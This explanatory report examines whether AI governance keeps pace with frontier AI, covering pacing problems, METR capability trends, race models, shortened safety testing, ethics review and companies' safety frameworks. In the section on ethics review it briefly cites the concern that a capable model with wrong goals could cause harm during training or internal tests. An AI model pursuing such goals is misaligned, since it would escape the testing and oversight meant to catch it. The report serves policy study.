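# Whether AI governance keeps pace with AI deployment, and who should regulate frontier AI

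## What it means for governance to keep pace with AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, answer questions in science and law, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that train them, called frontier developers, have released one generation after another since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Critics say these companies are racing one another and releasing ever more capable systems before ethical review or law can catch up.

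The complaint that governance lags behind AI raises two questions, whether institutions respond before the technology has moved on and who should respond. A company can rewrite its safety policy whenever it likes, but outsiders may be unable to hold it to the new text. A parliament can compel companies but usually needs years to pass a law. Showing that a body acted quickly therefore doesn't establish whether it was the right body to act.

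Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by releasing it to the public, opening it to selected customers or using it inside the company that developed it. Outsiders can easily miss internal use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use.

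Governance covers every rule and check on AI, including voluntary ones. Regulation is the part of governance that the law enforces, and it varies in strictness. A transparency law makes developers publish their safety policies and report incidents, but lets them decide whether to release a model. Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's permission to release a model, or in some versions even to train it. A law also has to define which models it covers. One common way is to set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model is covered.

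### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The worry that technology outruns the law is older than modern AI. Scholars call it the pacing problem, which is also the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant argues that technology is accelerating while legislation stalls, regulation becomes rigid and courts move slowly. He expects this to leave some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

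One of Marchant's examples comes from American air-pollution law. Congress tied regions' targets to an ozone standard and made no allowance for changes in that standard, although the same statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. The problem was foreseeable from the statute itself. Compute thresholds may have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model's results by using more computation when it answers, which a threshold on training computation does not count. Marchant's remedies would mostly build revision into the rule. They include sunset clauses (under which a law expires unless legislators renew it), mandatory periodic reviews, faster rule-making, and broad principles in place of detailed prescriptions.

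In the introduction to Marchant and colleagues' volume, Andrew Askland argues that regulators who start late will have more to learn and may delay a useful product while they learn it. He is answering the view that, until a technology nears the market, law need only deal with familiar matters such as contracts, patents and consent in experiments. He also warns of lock-in, where a technology becomes difficult or impossible to change once other economic and technical systems depend on it, even if a better design was available at the start.

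Lock-in is half of an argument that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, made in 1980. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why knowledge of a technology's effects rarely coincides with control over it. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only after people have built it into products, scaled it up and embedded it in social and economic life, which also makes it hard to alter.

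A parliament that could act within a month would ease the pacing problem but would not solve Collingridge's dilemma, because it still would not know which harms to legislate against. Collingridge advised making mistakes less damaging by keeping several technical options open, limiting entrenchment, and favouring corrigible decisions, in which people can find an error and reverse it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this advice. The decision to release an open-weight AI model is not corrigible, because the company publishes the trained parameters for anyone to copy and cannot recall them, whereas it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

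Bengio and colleagues describe both difficulties for AI. They write that the capabilities of the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", close to Collingridge's, in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

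### How fast AI is moving

"Month to month" is vague, and the most common attempt to put a number on it comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Its measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to work through a large set of tasks, and uses their average successful completion time as the length of each task. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length. In the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the horizon at success rate p is

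h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals one quarter. A model with β = 1 therefore has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, and a smaller β makes the gap wider still. Anyone quoting a horizon should give the success rate with it.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a recalculation with a larger set of tasks, put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's results, gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, to the chart on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR warned there that measurements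 above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, so the Mythos Preview figure is best read as a lower bound.

Estimates of the horizon's doubling time depend on the starting date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth may have accelerated from 2024. For models since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its old tasks and 131 days with its new ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, gives four months.

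These trends look more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ. The author could not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that could affect the doubling time as well.

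A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tests may not be able to do 12 hours of office work. METR cautions that its human testers resemble new hires with no background in a project, that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that models do worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks in those companies' real work than METR's chart suggests. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. His argument rests mainly on these two companies because he had little comparable data from Anthropic.

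METR's latest results partly support both readings, with progress fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update dated 20 November, added tests of work that involves judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR found continued exponential improvement in some capabilities, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

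Adoption is a separate measure of speed, and it affects lock-in more directly than capability does. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. A regulator in a country with few users may have more time to act before people depend on the technology, but probably has less influence over the companies that build it.

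### Five dates for measuring a response

For institutions, the measure to use is governance lag, the time from a triggering event or capability to a rule, a duty in force, or its first enforcement. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper about robots, gives a useful test for when a lag ends. A response counts if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, starts a funded programme of adjustment or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

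Institutions like to quote whichever date flatters them, so five dates are needed for a fair comparison.

| Date | What counts |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or capability that prompted the response, such as a model release or a serious incident |
| First proposal | The first published draft of the measure |
| Adoption | The final vote or signature or, for a voluntary promise, the day the company made it |
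| First duty in force | The first day on which a developer must comply |
| First enforcement | The first penalty, order or lawsuit under the measure |

The trigger is the most subjective of these dates. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT gives a much longer lag than counting from a particular accident in 2026, and both choices can be reasonable. A proposal can also come before the trigger if legislators were already at work when the event happened. A purely voluntary promise has no enforcement date, and by Liu's test it does not end the lag on its own, because it creates no enforceable obligation.

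Liu also separates the time it takes to notice a change from the time it takes to act on it. For frontier AI, noticing can take longer. When a company uses a model only internally, a regulator may learn of a new capability months after the developer did, so a lag measured from the public announcement understates the delay.

### Expressing a lag in doublings

Eighteen months is quick for a major law, but over that period the time horizon grows about sixfold if it doubles every seven months, and about 23-fold if it doubles every four. In general, a measure that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a lag of T months.

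| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in 18 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019 | 2.6 | about 6 times |
| 165 days | Models since 2023, METR's old tasks | 3.3 | about 10 times |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, METR's new tasks | 4.2 | about 18 times |
| 4 months | MIT Technology Review's figure | 4.5 | about 23 times |

Because the growth is exponential, the result is sensitive to the doubling time. Changing a four-month doubling time by 10% in either direction, about the largest change ErnestScribbler's variations produced, gives an increase of anywhere from 17 to 32 times. As a rough check, the rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours is a factor of about 206, or 7.7 doublings, in 35 months. That is one doubling every four and a half months, near the fast end of the table.

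Doublings in time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found almost no increase in difficulty between about 2 and 30 minutes, which makes going from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. About three of the 7.7 doublings since GPT-4 fall in that easier range. A governance lag of four doublings may therefore represent quite different amounts of progress in 2023 and 2026.

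The formula also assumes that the doubling time, d, stays fixed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review of Anthropic's internal data, published on 5 November, which found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that share very uncertain. If AI progress in general is speeding up like this, the formula understates how far behind a slow rule will be. However, the evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed from the public version most of what METR considered most useful. It is also limited, because the index behind the 1.9 figure covers tasks that are easy to verify.

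A time horizon measures the difficulty of mostly software-related tasks, so even an exact count of doublings would not measure danger. The risk from a model also depends on who can use it, what safeguards surround it and what it knows about subjects such as pathogens, and any of these can change while the horizon stays the same. Nor does a short lag prove that governance is good. A rule that arrives within one doubling may cover the wrong models or require useless paperwork, and if it is hard to amend, it fails Collingridge's test of corrigibility just as a locked-in technology does.

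Bengio and colleagues note that tort, criminal and contract law already apply to AI companies, so these companies are subject to some law even during a long lag before new rules arrive. Someone who uses a chatbot to commit fraud or break into a computer commits the same crime as someone who does it by hand, and a person injured by a faulty AI product can try to sue under product liability. How well these laws fit AI is uncertain, since a victim may have to trace the harm to a particular design choice and then show whether the developer, the firm that built the application or the user was responsible.

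## The argument that competition leads companies to release too early

The historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he writes that the only constraints on them are financial and physical. The critics' argument about the companies has four premises.

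1. Being first pays. A company that releases a better model before its rivals wins customers and investment.
2. Safety work costs time. Testing a model, fixing what the tests find and testing again all delay the release.
3. The harm falls partly on others. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the cost.
4. No outsider has to approve the release. The company decides for itself when it has tested enough.

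If all four hold, each company will tend to release too early. "Too early" can mean earlier than the companies would choose if they could agree on a date, or earlier than would be best for the public. A monopolist would face no pressure from rivals, but it might still release too early for the public because others would bear some of the harm.

The premise that companies need no outside approval to release a model fits the United States better than China, which requires providers of some public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launching them. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

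### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a small mathematical game. In the two-team version, each team has a capability, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the higher score builds the AI first. The winner then avoids disaster with probability s. Each team's payoff depends on what happens:

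- 1 if it wins and avoids disaster
- 1 − e if its rival wins and avoids disaster
- 0 if there is a disaster, whichever team caused it

The letter e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that one of them is ahead in capability by D. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival has two options. It can accept defeat, which gives it an expected payoff of (1 − e)s, or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which gives it almost s − D. Overtaking pays when

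s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win. This is s = D/e, capped at 1, where D is its lead and e is the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level to 0.4 and lowers the risk to 60%. If neither team has a lead, the winner takes no precautions.

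Both teams accept an 80% chance of disaster even though they would lose everything in one. The model can therefore produce a dangerous race without careless companies or harm to outsiders, but only if the prize for winning is large and a rival is close behind.

### Why the regulator's reach matters

The figures below are this report's own calculations from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, who did not study safety rules. The calculations use e = 1 and D = 0.2. A safety floor is a minimum value of s that a regulator enforces.

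| Safety floor | Who wins | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 for both teams | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.5 for the leader only | Rival | just under 0.3 | about 70% |
| 0.3 for the leader only | Rival | just under 0.1 | about 90% |

When the floor binds both teams, the rival cannot go below 0.5, so the leader can go up to 0.7 and still win, which makes it safer than the law requires. When the floor binds only the leader, the rival can overtake with any safety level below 0.3, and the leader isn't allowed to respond. The risk is slightly lower than with no rule, but the less capable team wins with weak precautions. In the last row, a mild floor of 0.3 that binds only the leader raises the risk above the 80% that the teams would have reached with no regulation. The same floor on both teams would have cut it to 50%.

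A regulator therefore needs to reach every company that could overtake the ones it regulates, but not those too far behind to do so. If the leader were ahead by 0.6, a floor of 0.5 on the leader alone would do no harm, because the rival couldn't win even if it took no precautions. The same arithmetic applies to a company that makes a voluntary promise, which may help to explain why some companies have later weakened theirs.

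Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches the same conclusion with a much more detailed model. It follows three companies from the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the inputs for racing companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which this period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the probability to about 4%. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow part of the way and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Because the racing figures are inputs, the results show how the incentives work but don't estimate the actual danger.

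Gan's model also suggests that the type of rule matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, a minimum safety requirement automatically slows a team down, but in Gan's a company can spend more on safety and keep racing. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of the 5% Gan assumes, lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about commitments by individual companies. According to a UChicago Harris (2026) article about the paper, a company in their model that credibly commits to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But it is hard to make a commitment credible when the company can revise it at will.

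### More competitors and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when there are more teams and when teams know less about one another. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
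|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, since the leader is likely to have a closer rival. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree that more firms generally means more speed and less safety. They also find that beyond a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect the result to be bad for them. According to Dziuda, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

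Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous counts against transparency laws, but it depends heavily on their assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalised the model by adding luck. In this version, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is usually stronger, so public information is safer than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

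Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to restrain one another over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If a firm can hide its internal progress until it deploys, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking an informal truce more tempting. For a race that lasts years, this model is probably a better guide than one in which each team chooses its level of safety only once.

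Fudenberg and Koh also show that self-interested firms don't always race. When the risk of a shared disaster is high enough, they pause whenever they get too far ahead of safety. At intermediate risk they may settle into either racing or restraint, and at low risk they race. However, the only disasters in the model are ones that end the firms' own profits. A harm that falls on the public but leaves the companies in business, such as a wave of fraud, gives them no such reason to pause.

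All of these models assume a valuable prize for getting ahead. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this work, criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races. Direct evidence on how people behave in such a race is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more, but it raised their chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

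Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. These findings modestly support the idea that rivals' behaviour matters more than the danger itself. But the players were individuals who risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people behave when the harm falls on others.

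### Reports of shorter testing

The best-known evidence from the companies themselves is an April 2025 Financial Times report by Cristina Criddle. Its main claim, according to Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, is that OpenAI had cut the time allowed for safety testing from months to days. Criddle's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares the new schedule with the six months testers had for GPT-4.

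Long tests can find problems that short ones miss. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) mentions concerns about GPT-4 that emerged only after two months of testing. It also reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the company's balance between speed and thoroughness.

Testing time could have fallen for reasons other than rivalry. Automated tests are faster than manual ones, and a company that has already tested several similar models may know better where to look. One tester's few days with a model may also be only a small part of the testing period. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports a tester's view that demand was driving the speed, which suggests that customers as well as competitors were pushing for early release. But the complaint was not new, since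 the article also mentions an earlier report that GPT-4o's launch in 2024 was rushed.

More recent testimony extends beyond OpenAI. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers had days to test a model instead of the weeks they once had. Testers often share a single connection with capped use, so they can't run large evaluations in that time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed the short windows and limited access to testers' dependence on the companies. He told Axios that because companies choose whether to grant access, testers have to "stay on their good side".

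OpenAI describes its external testing more favourably. It says it has given testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and in some cases direct access to a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. This access may let a tester learn more in a day than was possible in 2023, but it doesn't contradict the complaints about time. Neither Criddle's report nor Axios' rests on a published record of how long each model spent in testing. The evidence that some testers have less time is still fairly good, since different people gave similar accounts more than a year apart. The evidence that rivalry is the main cause is weaker and comes largely from the testers' interpretation.

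### What an ethics review would examine

Scientists who experiment on people face an outside check that AI companies mostly do not. In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule requires a review board to approve most research on people that the federal government funds or carries out. The board has at least five members, including one from outside science and one with no other connection to the institution. Before a study begins, the board checks that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that the researchers will select participants fairly. It also reviews how they will obtain informed consent, protect privacy and, where necessary, monitor participants' safety.

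Most commercial releases fall outside this system. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, whereas a company usually releases a product to sell it, and without federal funding. Even a deliberate experiment can escape review. In 2012 Facebook changed how many positive and negative posts appeared in the feeds of 689,003 users, to see whether this affected the users' own posts. Cornell University's ethics board decided it did not need to review a Cornell professor's involvement, because Facebook had run the experiment and he had seen only the results.

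Extending the Common Rule unchanged to AI products would not work well. Consent protects people who agree to use a chatbot, but not the victims of fraud that others commit with it. Under the rule, review boards are also not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, but those effects are a large part of the concern about AI.

A closer equivalent would be review by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body, licensed or designated by government, that checks AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that lawmakers should decide which systems need such a review. The factors they propose include:

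- how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it
- how many people the system affects and how vulnerable they are
- how far the system acts on its own, and whether it uses sensitive data
- whether people can contest its decisions
- whether an existing regulator can already assess it

Under these criteria the same model might need a review when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when someone uses it to draft emails. The reviewers would record the exact version they examined, its permitted and excluded uses, who operates it, whom it could affect and what they could not check. A new version would need a new review. This is more work than a single approval before launch, and it could become a burden for a company that updates its models every few weeks.

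*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a preprint, proposes that a breach of any critical safety condition should stop a release, however well the product scores elsewhere. An independent board would approve the human values that the model has to respect. How well the release rule works would depend on the quality of the test for each condition.

A review before public release may also come too late. In a post quoted by Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with the wrong goals could already cause harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, reviews would have to start before a company uses a model internally.

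### Objections to slowing down

Companies have commercial reasons to be careful. A developer whose model leaks data or gives dangerous advice can lose customers and face lawsuits. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that users' expectations and regulatory scrutiny can also influence how developers design models and what they disclose. Commercial pressure works best on faults that customers notice. A business will drop an unreliable coding assistant, but it has much less reason to drop a reliable one that also helps strangers break into other people's computers. Kalkar and colleagues add that businesses buying AI rarely get the information they need from developers to evaluate it properly.

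Delay also has victims of its own. Bengio and colleagues point to useful applications in healthcare, scientific research and education, and people who would have benefited from a model lose something while they wait. A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a product is worth B a month to the public, and t more months of testing would lower the probability of an accident costing L by an amount q. The delay is worthwhile if

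q × L > B × t.

If a product is worth $100 million a month and an accident would cost $20 billion, two months of testing justifies the delay only if it reduces the probability of the accident by more than one percentage point. People who disagree about delay often disagree about how much testing would reduce that probability and how much an accident would cost, and for frontier models neither is known with any precision. If a rival already offers a similar product, the public loses less by waiting. But if the rival's product is just as dangerous, testing also reduces the probability of an accident by less, because the rival's product may cause one anyway.

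In Gan's model, a slower pace reduces risk because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, going slowly only prolongs exposure if the danger comes from using powerful systems rather than from building new ones. The case for delay is therefore strongest when a company can say what it will test or fix in the extra weeks.

Other critics fear that regulation would protect the leading companies, and Fudenberg and Koh cite such warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and others. A review that costs $5 million is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but could stop a start-up. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by covering only the most capable models, whose developers already spend heavily on computing power. Some tension between safety and competition would remain, because the race models imply that fewer competitors would often be safer. According to UChicago Harris,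 Dziuda suggests policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, which is close to what the critics fear. Anyone who accepts the race argument has to decide how much market power to allow for the sake of caution.

Large companies' support for regulation is not good evidence either way. A company might want rules that keep out newcomers, but Bueno de Mesquita points out that it might also want common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The text of the proposed rule, especially whom it exempts and what compliance costs, is more informative than its supporters' motives.

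In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute the idea that AI development is a race. They write mainly about rivalry between the United States and China, but several of their points apply to companies. They argue that there is no finish line, that users switch easily between models, and that knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader often helps its competitors catch up. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also argue that talk of a race can create one, because each side treats the other's investment as a threat. They add that such talk gives companies an excuse for neglecting safety.

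These points weaken the claim that being first brings lasting dominance, but companies may hurry for much smaller gains. If a lead lasts four months, a two-month delay uses up half the time in which a company can profit from it. The race can be dangerous even if lasting dominance isn't real, because a company that believes in it will behave the same way. Arbel and Tokson themselves think racing undermines safety, and they want to drop the race metaphor partly so governments can consider safety standards and a measured pace of development.

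## The companies' own safety promises, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's launch, seven companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their models' weights (the trained parameters), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and help with problems such as climate change.

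The companies said they would keep these promises until regulation on the same issues came into force. But *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody set up a way to monitor the promises. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve had done so. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. A voluntary system can't bind a rival that doesn't join,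 and in the race model a minimum safety standard that bound only the leader could be worse than no standard.

### From a test result to a decision

The core of a safety framework is a company's promise to add certain safeguards or stop if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic's process ran roughly as follows.

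1. Staff tested a model thoroughly after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or after six months of later improvements.
2. They had to argue that the model was still well short of each capability threshold. One threshold was the ability to give significant help to people with basic scientific training who wanted to make biological weapons.
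3. If they could not make that argument, the model needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. These included filters on what users ask and what the model answers, and better protection against theft of the weights.
4. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer read reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and made the final decision. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

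Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) admits that the second step rarely gives a clear answer. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. In doubtful cases it has applied the stricter safeguards. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. The pacing problem therefore affects even the safety tests that a developer can run without anyone's permission.

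### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. They counted only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each case separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

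The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The 17% figure must be right, or close to it, because with eleven zeros and no full marks the average cannot exceed 21%. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but the average of 92% is inflated because companies that make no such models passed automatically. The average among those that do was 84%.

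Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks themselves against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, so the same companies look very different in the two studies.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
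| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (Google DeepMind's framework) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

Most of the difference comes from the use of different standards. Wang and colleagues gave a point for evidence that met a minimum reading of a vague promise, whereas SaferAI compared the document with risk management in industries that have had decades to develop it. A score of 18% does not mean that a company takes 18% of the necessary precautions. SaferAI estimates that a company could reach 54% just by copying the best provisions other developers have already published, which suggests that many of the gaps are a matter of choice. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified.

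Neither study measures whether a company keeps its promises in private. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. A score can also understate a company's practices, since the company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. The scores also don't show that the promises changed anything. All 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities, but they had strong commercial reasons to do so anyway. Scoring can establish whether a promise is precise enough for an outsider to notice when a company breaks it, and most frameworks do badly on that test.

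### Changes that companies did not announce

A score also goes out of date when the company rewrites its framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the twelve frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the threshold, who has to act or how strong the obligation is, then checked whether the company had disclosed each material change in its own announcement or changelog.

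The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these changes, the account left out what had changed, the direction of the change, or both. On a more lenient count, which accepts any mention of the general type of commitment, 30% went unmentioned. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one threshold at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. It replaced the 2020–2024 rate with an unspecified "historical" rate and dropped the 2x figure, while announcing that it had sharpened its capability levels.

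Zhu also reports that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. The share falls to about 48% when the 173 new commitments are included, so companies were adding commitments as well as loosening them. On the strict count, companies were more likely to be silent about weakening a commitment (70%) than about strengthening one (52%).

Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, so the gap between 30% and 64% is the least certain part of the result. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% on the same sample. Zhu proposes a simple remedy, a law requiring developers to list every material change and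 its direction.

### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put the necessary safety procedures in place in time, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that general promise. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the strictest measures for the most capable models in the second group.

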